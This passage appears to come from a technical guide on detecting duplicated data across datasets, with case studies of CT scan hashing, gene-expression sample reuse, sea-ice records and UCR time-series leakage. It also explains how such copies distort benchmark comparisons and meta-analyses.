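However, copying was widespread among the datasets. The researchers counted the 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a brain research repository, as one, which left 253. Of these, 136 overlapped with at least one other, and 107 of those 136 belonged to a single connected group. This group includes LiTS and other popular sets of abdominal scans, along with collections that absorbed them. For example, LiTS is part of both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those. A dataset needs only one matching scan to join the group, so two members may have no scans in common.

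Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each made up of a scan and its closest candidate from the search. Of the 1,000 pairs within the threshold, 989 were duplicates, as were 974 of the 4,000 pairs beyond it. False alarms were therefore rare, but the search missed enough duplicates that the researchers call their total a lower bound.

Some of the 974 missed pairs aren't strictly copies. In some of these, a CT scanner's software produced both images from the same measurements with different settings. Others are scans of one patient taken at different times after an injection of contrast dye. The researchers counted both kinds as duplicates because they pose similar risks when one scan is in the training data and the other is in the test data.

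### Testing a detector on known copies

Checking by hand reveals the kinds of alteration a detector misses only if the checker happens to come across them. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore made altered copies of 883 CT scans and tested whether each copy was within 100 bits of its original. They also checked whether any original was closer to an altered copy of another scan than to its own altered copy.

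| Alteration | Copies within 100 bits | Scans with a closer match to the wrong copy |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the range of brightness values | 96.2% | 3 of 883 |
| Cropping two voxels from every side | 8.7% | 8 of 883 |
| Adding two voxels to every side | 7.8% | 38 of 883 |
| Limiting the range and cropping | 8.5% | 7 of 883 |

Cropping two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from each side of a scan barely changes how it looks, but more than 90% of the copies were missed because their distances were above the threshold. The hashes still contained useful information, since the closest cropped scan was the right one in 875 of the 883 cases. However, finding the right scan this way is much easier among 883 candidates than among half a million.

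None of the 778,806 pairs of different scans in each test fell within the threshold, but the tests were too small to rule out many false matches in the full collection. A false-match rate of one in a million could easily produce no false matches in a test of that size, yet it would produce about 160,000 among the full collection's 160 billion possible pairs, more than all the duplicates the researchers reported. The 989 correct pairs out of 1,000 are better evidence that the reported matches are real.

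The researchers have put about 526,000 of their hashes online, so a hospital can look for matches without uploading any images. The hospital should compute its hashes with the researchers' script, because loading or orienting a scan differently can change its hash.

### Shared samples in gene-expression studies

Gene-expression data record how active each gene is in a sample of tissue or cells. Researchers often reuse samples from earlier studies, especially those from healthy controls, and deposit them again as part of a new dataset. In *BioDataome*, Lakiotaki, Vorniotakis and colleagues (2018) describe a database that marks such reuse across about 5,600 datasets, mostly of gene expression. They compared the datasets in pairs and listed, for each one, the others that shared at least one sample with it.

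Before comparing the data, Lakiotaki and colleagues processed all datasets from the same technology in the same way. Many common methods adjust the samples in a study together, so the same sample could end up with different values in two studies. The researchers favour a method called SCAN, which adjusts each sample using only its own measurements, so the same raw sample should get the same values in every study.

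Reuse was common among datasets from the most widely used type of microarray, a chip that measures thousands of genes at once. The datasets in the largest connected group from this chip were all about lung diseases. The researchers found less sharing among mouse datasets, probably because new mouse samples are cheaper to obtain, and none among datasets from RNA sequencing, a newer technology. Two datasets were linked if they shared even one sample, so these results show which datasets overlap but not by how much.

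Comparing processed values works only if both datasets contain the same measurement, because measuring the same tumour again gives slightly different values. In *The Doppelgänger Effect* (2016), Waldron, Riester and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap among cancer studies and found probable duplicates in more than half of them. Some matching samples came from studies that were done on different continents, used different technologies, or were published years apart.

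The doppelgangR software calculates the Pearson correlation between samples, which measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, regardless of scale. Bioconductor's *doppelgangR 1.12.0* explains that the software flags pairs whose correlation is unusually high compared with those among other samples, rather than using one fixed threshold. It can also look for patients with similar clinical records.

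This approach works only if samples from different patients differ more than repeated measurements of one patient's sample. That is usually true of cancers with many genetic changes, but in other tissues two people's samples may be too alike to tell apart, so Waldron and colleagues are right to call their matches "probable". At least one of their findings held up. Lakiotaki and colleagues report that Waldron's group discovered a sample mix-up in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of cancer data, and that the discovery led to the removal of 50 profiles in August 2015.

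Correlations can also reveal exact copies by accident. *Cleaning the Medicago Microarray Database to Improve Gene Function Analysis* describes a quality check on gene-expression data from Medicago, a plant related to alfalfa. The researchers calculated the correlation between repeated measurements of the same sample, and the results for two groups of measurements agreed to six decimal places. The database contained 12 columns of data twice and attributed the two sets to different studies. One column was called `Root_A17_control_1` in one set and `HairyRoot_WT_Myc_CK_1` in the other.

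### Choosing a threshold

Every method that looks for similar rather than identical records needs a threshold. A strict one misses altered copies, and a loose one flags records that are merely alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that two datasets of 1,000 records each have 100 records in common, some of them altered. There are a million pairs to compare:

| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | False alarms | Share of flagged pairs that are copies |
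|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |

The loose threshold flags only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, yet half of the pairs it flags are false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as datasets grow. If both datasets were ten times larger, with ten times as many shared records, there would be about 100 times as many false alarms but only ten times as many copies to find.

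In the medical study, about 24% of the hand-checked pairs more than 100 bits apart were duplicates, as were 14% of those more than 200 bits apart and 8% of those more than 300 bits apart. A higher threshold would therefore have caught some of the missed copies, but even 300 bits would not have caught them all.

The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* gives an example from medical records. If a hospital wrongly merges the records of two patients, it may withhold a treatment from one because the other is allergic to it. If it fails to merge two records of the same patient, it may give that patient a fatal drug. Someone cleaning a test set can usually discard a few records that aren't copies without much harm, so a loose threshold makes sense, but accusing a publisher of copying requires much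 stronger evidence.

An auditor can often limit both missed copies and false alarms by collecting candidates with a loose threshold, then confirming them with a slower, more exact comparison. For images, the second step could mean lining up the two pictures and comparing them pixel by pixel. It removes false alarms but can't recover a copy that the first step missed.

### Paraphrase and translation

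For some copies, no threshold works. Suppose someone rewrites "how many apples does Ann have left today" as "what number of apples remains in Ann's possession this afternoon". The two questions share no three-word piece, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. A German translation would also score 0.

Prompts with different questions can also get a high score. If two prompts begin with the same 100 words of instructions and end with entirely different ten-word questions, each prompt has 108 three-word pieces, and they share 98 of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 98/118, or 0.83. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also match these two prompts and every other pair of texts. Removing the shared instructions before the comparison would prevent the false match but wouldn't help find the paraphrase.

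An alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a suitable model, this can match paraphrases and translations. But "Ann had nine apples and ate two" and "Ann had nine apples and ate three" get very similar embeddings even though they lead to different answers, so any match also needs a check of details such as numbers and names.

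The auditor can also compare the datasets' sources instead of their text. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,077 questions about figures in cell biology papers, along with 548,450 training examples of the same kind. Language models wrote the questions, so two questions about the same figure may share few words. The researchers therefore removed every training example whose paper had the same title or DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) as a paper used in the benchmark.

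This rule misses an overlap if the same figure appears in two papers, such as a study and a later review, or if a preprint has a different title and DOI from the published version. Li, Li and colleagues add checks for overlapping text and images, which can catch some of these cases. If such checks find nothing, an auditor can claim only that they did not confirm any overlap, and the strength of that claim depends on how well the checks detect known copies. The medical scan detector would also miss almost every copy if someone had cropped two voxels from every side of every scan.

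## What a match proves and how to report it

When a comparison does find matches, an auditor may want to draw any of four conclusions from them:

1. The records agree.
2. The agreement isn't a coincidence.
3. The datasets share a source.
4. Someone made one dataset from the other.

The comparison alone settles the first conclusion, but each of the others needs further evidence. Matching scans, for example, often support nothing beyond the third. Kirchhoff and colleagues caution that their matches are evidence of overlap but don't explain how a scan got from one dataset to another. They mention that FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include a third dataset, AutoPET. The two can therefore contain the same scans even if neither was made from the other.

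### Could the matches be chance?

Suppose one file has m records, another has n, and a random record from the first has a probability p of agreeing with a random record from the second. There are m × n pairs, so the number of matching pairs to expect by chance is

E = m × n × p.

If two unrelated files each have 100 records of five independent yes/no answers, and yes and no are equally likely, the probability p that a pair of records matches is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The expected number of matching pairs, E, is then 100 × 100 / 32 = 312.5, so hundreds of matches wouldn't show that the files contain the same data. High containment wouldn't show it either, because each record in the first file has a 96% chance of matching at least one record in the second.

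Long records of precise measurements almost never match by chance. If each record has 20 independent measurements, and each measurement has a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing, the probability p that two unrelated records match is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Two files of a million records each form 10¹² pairs, so the expected number of chance matches, E, is 10⁻²⁸. The probability of even one chance match can't exceed E, so when E is far below 1, a single match is enough to rule out coincidence.

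It is easy to underestimate p. If 90% of the answers to each yes/no question are "yes", two random records agree on any one question 82% of the time and on all five 37% of the time. The two files of 100 records should then have about 3,707 matching pairs, not 312.5.

Dependence between fields has a similar effect, because multiplying the fields' probabilities is valid only if the fields are independent. In the extreme case, where each person gives the same answer to all five questions, the five fields provide no more information than one. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, p then rises to 1/2 and E to 5,000.

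Measurements can be just as dependent even when they look independent. *Reusability-targeted enrichment of sea ice core data* (Simson, Yildiz and Kowalski, 2025) combined measurements from 287 polar sea ice cores. In one of its source datasets, the temperatures along each core were interpolated along a straight line from one surface measurement to an estimate for the bottom of the ice, so a column of 20 temperatures would contain only two independent numbers.

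Suppose two unrelated files each have 100 such cores, all with temperatures at the same 20 depths. If surface temperatures agree 1 time in 100, and bottom temperatures, which are always near the freezing point of seawater, agree half the time, then p, the chance that a pair of cores matches, is 1/200. An auditor should expect 50 matches by chance among the 10,000 pairs. If the auditor treated the 20 temperatures as independent, even one chance match would look impossible. Simson and colleagues found interpolation mentioned only in the accompanying articles, never in the datasets, so an auditor who looked only at the data could easily make this mistake.

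When the dependence is hard to calculate, an auditor can estimate p by comparing each file with a third one of the same kind that can't share its records, such as measurements from a different expedition. If the unrelated file produces nearly as many matches, the original matches are weak evidence. The third file has to be similar to the other two, because cores from much warmer ice would produce too few chance matches. An auditor who searches many pairs of datasets should also add up the expected chance matches across all of them, because a coincidence that is unlikely in one pair may be likely among thousands.

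### Do the datasets share a source?

Even if a match isn't a coincidence, the two datasets may be separate measurements of the same thing. If two teams measure the temperature of the same ice, their readings should be close, and after rounding many will be equal.

Digits beyond an instrument's accuracy help tell a copy from a repeated measurement. Several of the sea-ice datasets give temperatures to two or three decimal places, although the thermometers were accurate only to 0.1 or 0.2 degrees. A second team would rarely get the same third decimal place repeatedly, so agreement there suggests that both files contain the same readings. This doesn't apply if the digits come from a formula, as they do in the interpolated temperatures. Simson and colleagues rounded overly precise values to one decimal place before adding them to their database. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed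 useful evidence, so an auditor should compare the source files instead of the compiled version.

Shared errors are even better evidence. One sea-ice dataset puts the top of a section of ice at a depth of 0.900 metres and the bottom at 0.110 metres, presumably a typing error for 1.100. Another source names a salinity meter, the Cond 310i, that its manufacturer doesn't seem to have made. Two teams can measure the same true value independently, but they are unlikely to make the same typing error or name the same nonexistent instrument. If either mistake turned up in another dataset, the two datasets would almost certainly have a common source.

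Some errors recur independently because common software produces them. For example, spreadsheet programs have turned the gene name SEPT2 into a date in many unrelated files. An auditor should ask how an error could have arisen before counting it as evidence of a match.

### Which dataset came first?

A shared error usually doesn't show who copied from whom. Either publisher may have copied from the other, or both may have copied from a third file that the auditor has never seen. The last possibility is the hardest to rule out, because the unseen file could contain everything in both datasets.

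Differences between two copies are more informative than their similarities. If one copy has values with two decimal places and the other has the same values rounded to one, the rounded copy is probably the later one, because nobody can recover 7.38 from 7.4 alone. At the least, the rounded copy can't be the only source of the precise values.

However, someone may have calculated the extra digits later. In some sea-ice datasets, researchers interpolated temperatures to match the depths of the salinity measurements. If the rounded temperatures are −2.6 °C at 10 centimetres and −2.0 °C at 20 centimetres, interpolation gives −2.45 °C at 12.5 centimetres. The new value has more decimal places but contains no new measurement. Imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates, can also add digits, as can a change of units. For example, 7.4 °F becomes −13.667 °C. An auditor can test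 for a unit change by converting the values back. If they all become Fahrenheit temperatures with one decimal place, the extra digits probably came from the conversion.

Size is another clue to which file came from the other. If one file has only 900 of another's 1,000 records, it can't have supplied the other 100, which suggests it is an extract from the larger file, though it could also be the original if someone later added 100 records.

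*Constructing and Using Cell Type Populations of the Human Reference Atlas* (Bueckle, Herr and colleagues, 2025) describes a biological atlas that draws on four data portals, with some datasets available from more than one of them. It explains that researchers may publish a dataset with the first preprint of a paper, a slightly larger version with a revised preprint, and a final version with the published article. A paper's title and author list may change along the way, which makes it harder to recognise the dataset versions as related.

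The extra records may show which explanation is right. If all 100 come from one additional hospital or a later month, someone probably added them. If they are scattered throughout the data and all have missing values, someone probably removed them from the smaller file.

Upload dates are weak evidence of when data were made because they only show when someone put a file on a website. A research team may deposit its original measurements years after a colleague has published a dataset derived from them, and moving an old dataset to a new repository may give it a new upload date. Even collection dates can be unreliable. One sea-ice dataset gives 17 September for a core that the related article dates to 18 September. An upload date is more useful as the latest date by which the data must have existed, provided the repository doesn't allow anyone to replace a file unnoticed.

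### The same sea ice in two repositories

Simson and colleagues faced most of these problems when they compiled their sea-ice database, RESICE. It combines 138 sources, including 107 datasets from three repositories. Two of the repositories, Pangaea and the Australian Antarctic Data Centre, have staff who check submissions by hand, but they may still miss a copy held elsewhere.

The researchers found that two datasets on Pangaea appeared to be duplicates of two at the Australian centre. The datasets had the same coordinates and expeditions, and equivalent measurements, but the entries didn't cite each other. They also weren't exact copies. For the core SIPEX-01, the Pangaea version had one more temperature, while the Australian version had more information about data quality.

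The evidence supports the first three conclusions fairly well. The measurements agree apart from small differences, and whole profiles from the same coordinates are unlikely to match by chance. The shared expeditions and coordinates also make a common source by far the most plausible explanation.

It is much less clear which copy came from which. The Pangaea copy has a temperature that the Australian copy lacks, so the Australian copy can't be its only source unless someone estimated that value later. The Australian copy could have come from Pangaea if someone dropped that temperature and added the notes on quality. Both could also have come from the researchers' own files. This seems the most likely explanation, since both sites name the same scientist, Lannuzel, as an author, but the data don't prove it.

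Simson and colleagues kept the Pangaea datasets and left out the Australian ones, which prevented the same cores from appearing twice. They could do this without knowing which datasets were copied from which, but choosing either copy was a compromise because neither was complete.

Simson and colleagues also examined a third candidate, a pair of Pangaea datasets by Kramer and colleagues. These seemed redundant too, because they had the same expedition name, SIPEX, and the same dates as one of the duplicated datasets. But the coordinates and measurements differed, so the team concluded that different measurements had been taken on the same cruise and kept all three datasets. Removing duplicates by expedition and date alone would have discarded real data.

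The published account of these checks identifies the datasets and describes the extra temperature, but it doesn't give the number of matching values or the rules for calling two values equivalent. That is enough to explain the choices in a compilation, but a reader who wanted to check whether the datasets are duplicates would have to repeat the comparison.

### What an audit report should contain

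A good report lets someone else repeat the comparison and see exactly where the two datasets differ. Here is a short example for two invented files of ice-core readings:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The files have the same values for depth, temperature and salinity in every reading they share |
| Inputs | File A, version 1, and file B, version 2, each with its download address, date and full SHA-256 hash |
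| Method | Match readings by core and depth, then compare values to two decimal places; rules fixed before the comparison |
| Code | The script, the versions of the software it uses, and the command that runs it |
| Matches, A in B | 240 of 240 readings |
| Matches, B in A | 240 of 243 readings |
| Unmatched records | Rows 17, 88 and 201 of B; row 17 is an extra temperature, and the others belong to a core that isn't in A |
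| Chance | No matches between A and an unrelated file of the same kind |
| Direction | Not established, although A alone couldn't have supplied all of B |
| Alternatives excluded | Separate measurements on the same cruise, because the coordinates and the final decimal places agree |
| Alternatives remaining | Both files may come from a third one |

The claim should name one of the four levels of sameness (bytes, values, records or underlying observations) and the fields it covers.

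The hashes identify the files the auditor compared, so a reader can tell whether a different result comes from a different file. A version number alone isn't enough, because a publisher may change a file without changing the number.

The report should give match counts in both directions because either count alone can mislead. In the example, "All 240 readings match" would be true, but it leaves out the three extra readings in B. If a file contains repeated records, the report should also state whether each record could match only once, because without that limit one common record in B could account for 50 matches in A.

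Unmatched records are worth listing even when 99% of the records agree, because they often contain the best evidence about the datasets' history. In the sea-ice case, one extra temperature was the main clue to which dataset was derived from the other. Having to list the exceptions also keeps an auditor from dismissing awkward ones as noise.

The part about alternatives takes the most judgement, so each statement in it needs its own evidence. The tags from the UCR audit would work here too, since they separate what a document states from what an auditor computed or inferred. The report should also include pairs that proved different, such as the two measurement sets from the SIPEX cruise, so that nobody has to investigate them again.

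### MAP and Croissant

An audit report is most useful if other people's software can find its conclusions. Two recent machine-readable formats can record some of them.

Kirchhoff and colleagues designed MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance) for collections made from many medical image datasets. It records information at two levels. For the collection, it records the datasets included, what the collection's makers know about overlaps, and how they handled duplicates. For each dataset, it records the identity, licence and citation, whether the collection uses all or part of it, what it derives from, and the main transformations. A web tool helps people fill in the fields and save them as JSON. The researchers kept MAP small so that people would be more willing to use it.

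Croissant is a more general format for describing machine learning datasets. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that several popular repositories already supported the format, covering hundreds of thousands of datasets. Version 1.1 came out in January 2026. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends recording provenance with PROV-O, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium. For example, the property `prov:wasDerivedFrom` can link ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted images, to the original ImageNet.

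| Question | MAP | Croissant 1.1 | What the audit report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the data the same? | Full, partial or subset reuse | `sameAs`, a link to another page for the same dataset | The level of sameness and the fields compared |
| Which files? | Dataset identity and citation | `version`, and `sha256` for each file | Hashes of the files that the auditor compared |
| What came from what? | Derivation and main transformations | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` and `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | The evidence for the direction |
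| How much overlaps? | Overlap assessments and decisions about duplicates | Provenance notes on files, fields or single values | Match counts, unmatched records and code |

MAP is better for recording that a collection contains duplicates and what its makers did about them. Croissant is better for identifying files and can describe provenance in finer detail. Its specification shows how to attach an annotator's identifier, gender and age to every label in a dataset. An auditor could attach the source record's identifier to each derived record in the same way. MAP's two levels don't allow for this.

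A statement about a dataset's source can be false in a Croissant file or in a written description. MLCommons (2026), announcing Croissant 1.1, promised "machine-actionable provenance for complete data lineage", but the lineage can be complete only if the publisher knows it and enters it. Croissant doesn't require the provenance properties, so a dataset can meet the specification without them. A publisher who hides a source can leave it out of either format just as easily.

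The `sameAs` property and the hashes could also mislead an auditor. `sameAs` doesn't specify a level of sameness, so it could link two copies with different rounding. Hashes are optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with versions. The first example in the specification has 32-character values in its `sha256` fields, which is the length of an MD5 hash, not a SHA-256 one. An auditor should recompute the hashes instead of copying them from the description.

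For "live" datasets, which keep growing, MLCommons advises against giving a hash for any file that is still changing, and against changing the version number just because new data have arrived. Two people could then download the same version of a stock-price dataset a month apart and get different records. The auditor therefore has to save a copy, or at least record the date and the file's hash.

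The publisher can state the conclusion in MAP or Croissant and link to the full audit report, where readers can check the evidence.

### When the data are private

Hospitals and companies often can't publish the records they compare, but they can usually publish the comparison code, the matching rules, the total counts in both directions, and a hash of each large file. Someone with permission to see the data can then repeat the comparison on the same files. Croissant can also record access conditions in a machine-readable form, such as limiting a dataset to non-commercial health research.

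A list of unmatched records may reveal people's identities. If two hospital datasets contain the same 500 patients except for one, even a short description of the exception could identify that person. The public report can instead give the number of unmatched records and the general reasons for them, with the full list in a restricted version. If the auditor publishes a hash of the restricted version, a later reader with access can confirm that nobody has changed it.

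Outsiders can guess short records from their hashes, so two hospitals that want to compare individual patients can use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. Both hospitals hash their own records with the same key, compare the results, and publish only the counts. Outsiders can't test guesses without the key, but either hospital still could, so the hospitals need to have some trust in each other or have an independent party do the matching.

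Perceptual image hashes like those of Kirchhoff and colleagues reveal much less than the scans would, since each hash is in effect a coarse 16-by-16 black-and-white version of the scan. But someone who already had a copy of a patient's scan could compute its hash and find out whether the patient was in the private dataset. If being in the dataset reveals a diagnosis, the hospital should also keep the hashes private and let an independent auditor run the comparison and publish the totals.

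## How unnoticed copies change results

Unnoticed copies distort results in two independent ways. If the same data appear under several names in a list of benchmarks or studies, one result is counted several times, which makes the body of evidence look larger than it is. If the same data appear in both the training set and the test set, known as leakage, individual scores change because a model can score well by remembering answers.

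### One dataset with several votes

Researchers often compare two classifiers by counting the datasets on which each does better. If the classifiers are equally good, each is as likely as the other to do better on any dataset, so the count for either one should behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. A sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a count at least as lopsided as the one observed.

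Suppose classifier A beats classifier B on nine datasets out of ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Ten of them have nine wins for A, and one has ten. Equally lopsided results in B's favour count too, so the two-sided p-value is

2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.021.

This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant. But if three of A's nine wins came from the same data under three names, A has really won on seven datasets out of eight, and the p-value is

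2 × (8 + 1) / 256 = 0.070.

The classifiers and their scores are the same as before, but the difference is no longer significant.

Copies can also hide a difference. If A wins on seven datasets out of ten, the p-value is 0.34. But if its three losses all came from the same data, they count as one loss, and A's record is seven wins out of eight, which is much stronger evidence for A.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. But both tests treat the datasets as independent, so switching tests doesn't solve the problem. Demšar notes that the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of records in them, and that it is usually well below 30. With so few datasets, two extra copies can decide the outcome.

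Unnoticed copies can change which model wins a comparison. If model A does better on one dataset and model B does better on two others, B wins two to one. But if A's dataset is counted three times because it appears under three names, A wins three to two. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) notes that even modest changes to a set of tasks can change the winner when researchers compare many models.

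The UCR archive's three Pig datasets are an example of this. Swelam and colleagues argue that when curators turn the channels of one recording into separate datasets, a single source gets "several correlated votes" in the archive's overall score.

Different benchmarks can also contain the same dataset. *MulTaBench* (2026) draws on four existing benchmarks for models that make predictions from tables containing text. The Wine Review dataset is in all four, and at least seven others are in two of them. A model's lead on all four benchmarks therefore counts as fewer than four independent results. Merging the duplicates left 56 distinct datasets.

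One of the four, CARTE, also repeats some of its own datasets. According to *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text* (2025), three of its wine datasets each appear twice, once with price as the value to predict and once with rating. Price and rating are often strongly correlated, so a model that predicts one well will probably predict the other well. The paper groups CARTE's 51 datasets into about 14 to 20 subject areas, which suggests that the benchmark is less varied than its size implies, although datasets on the same subject can come from different sources.

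### The effective number of datasets

The sign test example treats datasets as either identical or independent, but related datasets are often somewhere in between. Suppose an auditor averages the difference between two models' scores over n datasets. If each difference has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent datasets, it would be σ²/n. The number of independent datasets that would give an equally reliable average is therefore

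n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, this equals n, and if r is 1, it equals 1. If the three Pig datasets had a correlation of 0.8, for example, they would count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent datasets.

When some pairs are more closely related than others, r is the average correlation over all pairs. Ten datasets form 45 pairs. If three of the datasets are identical and the rest are unrelated, three pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other 42 have a correlation of 0, so r is 3/45. The effective number is then 10 / (1 + 9 × 3/45), or 6.25.

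The effective number is less than eight, even though the list has eight distinct datasets, because an ordinary average puts 30% of the weight on a single source. Removing the two surplus copies would raise the effective number to eight, making the average more reliable.

Small correlations matter in a long list. An average of only 0.04 would reduce 51 datasets to an effective 17.

The formula assumes that the differences have the same variance on every dataset and that each dataset has equal weight. It applies to averages, so an auditor can't simply put the effective number into a sign test. Estimating r requires scores from many models, and the auditor must first subtract each model's overall average. Otherwise, unrelated datasets would look correlated because strong models do well on nearly all of them.

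### A treatment that looked better than it was

Medical researchers measured the effect of double counting long before machine learning researchers did. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, so it can count the same patients twice if their data appears in more than one publication.

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, looked for repeated data among trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. They found 84 published reports of randomised trials, covering 11,980 patients who had received the drug. But 14 of the reports repeated data from nine other trials, and this was not clearly stated in any of them. Without the repeats, there were 70 trials and 8,645 patients.

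To measure how duplicates changed the drug's apparent benefit, Tramèr and colleagues took the comparison with the most duplicates, a 4-milligram injection against a placebo. They used the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one patient who would have vomited on the placebo. A lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports included | Number of reports | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval |
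|---|---|---|---|
| Originals that nobody republished | 16 | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
| Originals that someone republished | 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| All originals and their six duplicates | 25 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

Including the duplicates lowered the number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9, the 23% overestimate reported in the study. Measured as patients spared from vomiting per 100 treated, the drug's apparent benefit rose by 31%, from about 15.6 to 20.4.

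Copying trials at random would mainly have made the estimate look more precise. The estimate itself changed because the republished trials had shown much larger benefits than the others. The same could happen with benchmarks if people tend to republish the datasets on which a popular method does well.

The duplicates were hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports had no authors in common. Other duplicates described a different anaesthetic, added a group of patients, or appeared in another language. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed most of them by asking the authors or the manufacturer. For two trials whose authors didn't reply, the team relied on identical results in both reports.

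The 23% figure comes from one comparison involving one drug, so it isn't a typical effect. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in six meta-analyses, or 6.9% of those it examined, and could recalculate only two of them. In one, the duplicates raised the average effect by about 7%, from 2.01 to 2.14, but widened the confidence interval, so duplicates don't always create false precision. In the other, they didn't change the average effect.

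### When related datasets can stay

The simplest remedy is to keep one copy and delete the rest, as Landsgesell and colleagues did for ScoringBench. For HAKARI-Bench, the collection of 551 search tasks, Tateno instead kept tasks from the same original dataset because they use different samples or languages, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Tateno limits double counting by relying mainly on a macro average, which first combines the tasks within each of the 35 benchmarks and then gives each benchmark the same weight. A micro average gives every task the same weight. MNanoBEIR, which consists of 13 datasets in 14 languages each, has 182 tasks that make up 33% of the micro average but less than 3% of the macro average. The public leaderboard still shows the micro average by default because it is easier to interpret when users filter the tasks.

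The macro average doesn't reliably reduce the weight of duplicates, however. Three of the eight tasks in the benchmark NanoLaw are also among the 14 in NanoRTEB. The resulting six entries make up 1.1% of the micro average but 1.7% of the macro average, because the macro average gives more weight to each task in a small benchmark.

A more direct solution is to give each source one vote and divide it among the datasets made from that source. Each Pig dataset would then count for a third of a vote. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, suggests the same rule for duplicated files, where each copy of a file that occurs c times gets a weight of 1/c.

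Keeping related datasets is reasonable if they test different things, their connection is public, and they are not counted as independent in the overall result. GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2 meet the first condition even though they contain the same gestures, because one tests a model on a new session with people it was trained on and the other tests it on new people. The case for CARTE's paired wine tasks is weaker, because price and rating are closely related and a model can use each to predict the other.

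In *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026) defend the many papers from RAPIDO, a trial of treatments for rectal cancer. Separate papers cover treatment failure, scan quality and patients' quality of life, and all of them identify the trial they came from. But they all report on one trial, and the Cochrane organisation's standards require reviewers to group such reports and count the study once.

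### How leakage raises a score

Giving copies less weight in an overall average doesn't help if a model has already seen the test items in training. Let d be the share of test items that have a copy in the training set. The test accuracy is then

d × (accuracy on duplicated items) + (1 − d) × (accuracy on the rest).

The UCR dataset Crop contains sequences of satellite measurements for individual pixels, which a classifier has to sort by type of land cover. In the test set, 16.4% of the series have an exact copy in the training set. MiniRocket, a fast classifier for time series, has an accuracy of 0.992 on these and 0.722 on the others. Its overall accuracy is therefore

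0.164 × 0.992 + 0.836 × 0.722 = 0.766.

The overall accuracy is 4.4 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new series. This gap equals the share of series that are copies, d, multiplied by the difference between the accuracy on copies and the accuracy on new series. It is therefore large only if there are many copies and the model does much better on them.

The calculation doesn't prove that the copies caused the whole gap, because the duplicated series might have been easier anyway. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model without the copies and test it on the same items, much as Larson and Leach did for malware images.

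Leakage can also rank a worse model first. Suppose 30% of a test set has copies in the training data. Model A gets all of the copied items and 70% of the rest right, for a total of 79%. Model B gets 80% of the copied items and 75% of the rest right, for a total of 76.5%. Model A ranks higher even though Model B is better on new data.

Allamanis found evidence of this problem in models that predict the next word or symbol in a program. He trained a small neural network on JavaScript files from GitHub, many of which were near copies of each other, and tested it with and without the test files that resembled training files. Without those files, its overall accuracy fell from 55.1% to 49.1%, and its accuracy on names that programmers had made up, such as variable names, fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Rare names are hard to predict unless the model has seen the same file before.

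When Allamanis made the network larger, the gap grew, probably because a larger network can memorise more. A test set with copies can therefore favour large models over small ones. He recommends also testing a simple method that only memorises, such as one that looks up the most similar training item. If it does surprisingly well, the test set may contain copies.

Sometimes a test should include copies. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that restores readable names to scrambled code. Users often submit code containing well-known libraries, which the tool is meant to recognise, so removing every copy would make the test less realistic.

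### The duplicate check on the UCR archive

Swelam and colleagues checked all 128 UCR datasets for test series that also occur in the training set. They loaded each series at its original length, wrote its values as 64-bit numbers with the same code for every missing value, and compared hashes of the resulting bytes. They left the labels out of the hashes, so the check could also find identical series with different labels.

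Seventeen datasets had at least one exact match between the training and test sets. The last column of the table, calculated with the formula for leakage, shows the overall accuracy minus the accuracy on test items without an exact match in the training set.

| Dataset | Test series with a copy in training | Share | MiniRocket accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
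| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 37.2% | 1.000 | 0.991 | +0.3 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 16.4% | 0.992 | 0.722 | +4.4 |
| WormsTwoClass | 10 of 77 | 13.0% | 1.000 | 0.746 | +3.3 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 13.0% | 1.000 | 0.701 | +3.9 |
| InsectEPGSmallTrain | 15 of 249 | 6.0% | 1.000 | 0.991 | +0.1 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 2.7% | 0.365 | 0.752 | −1.0 |
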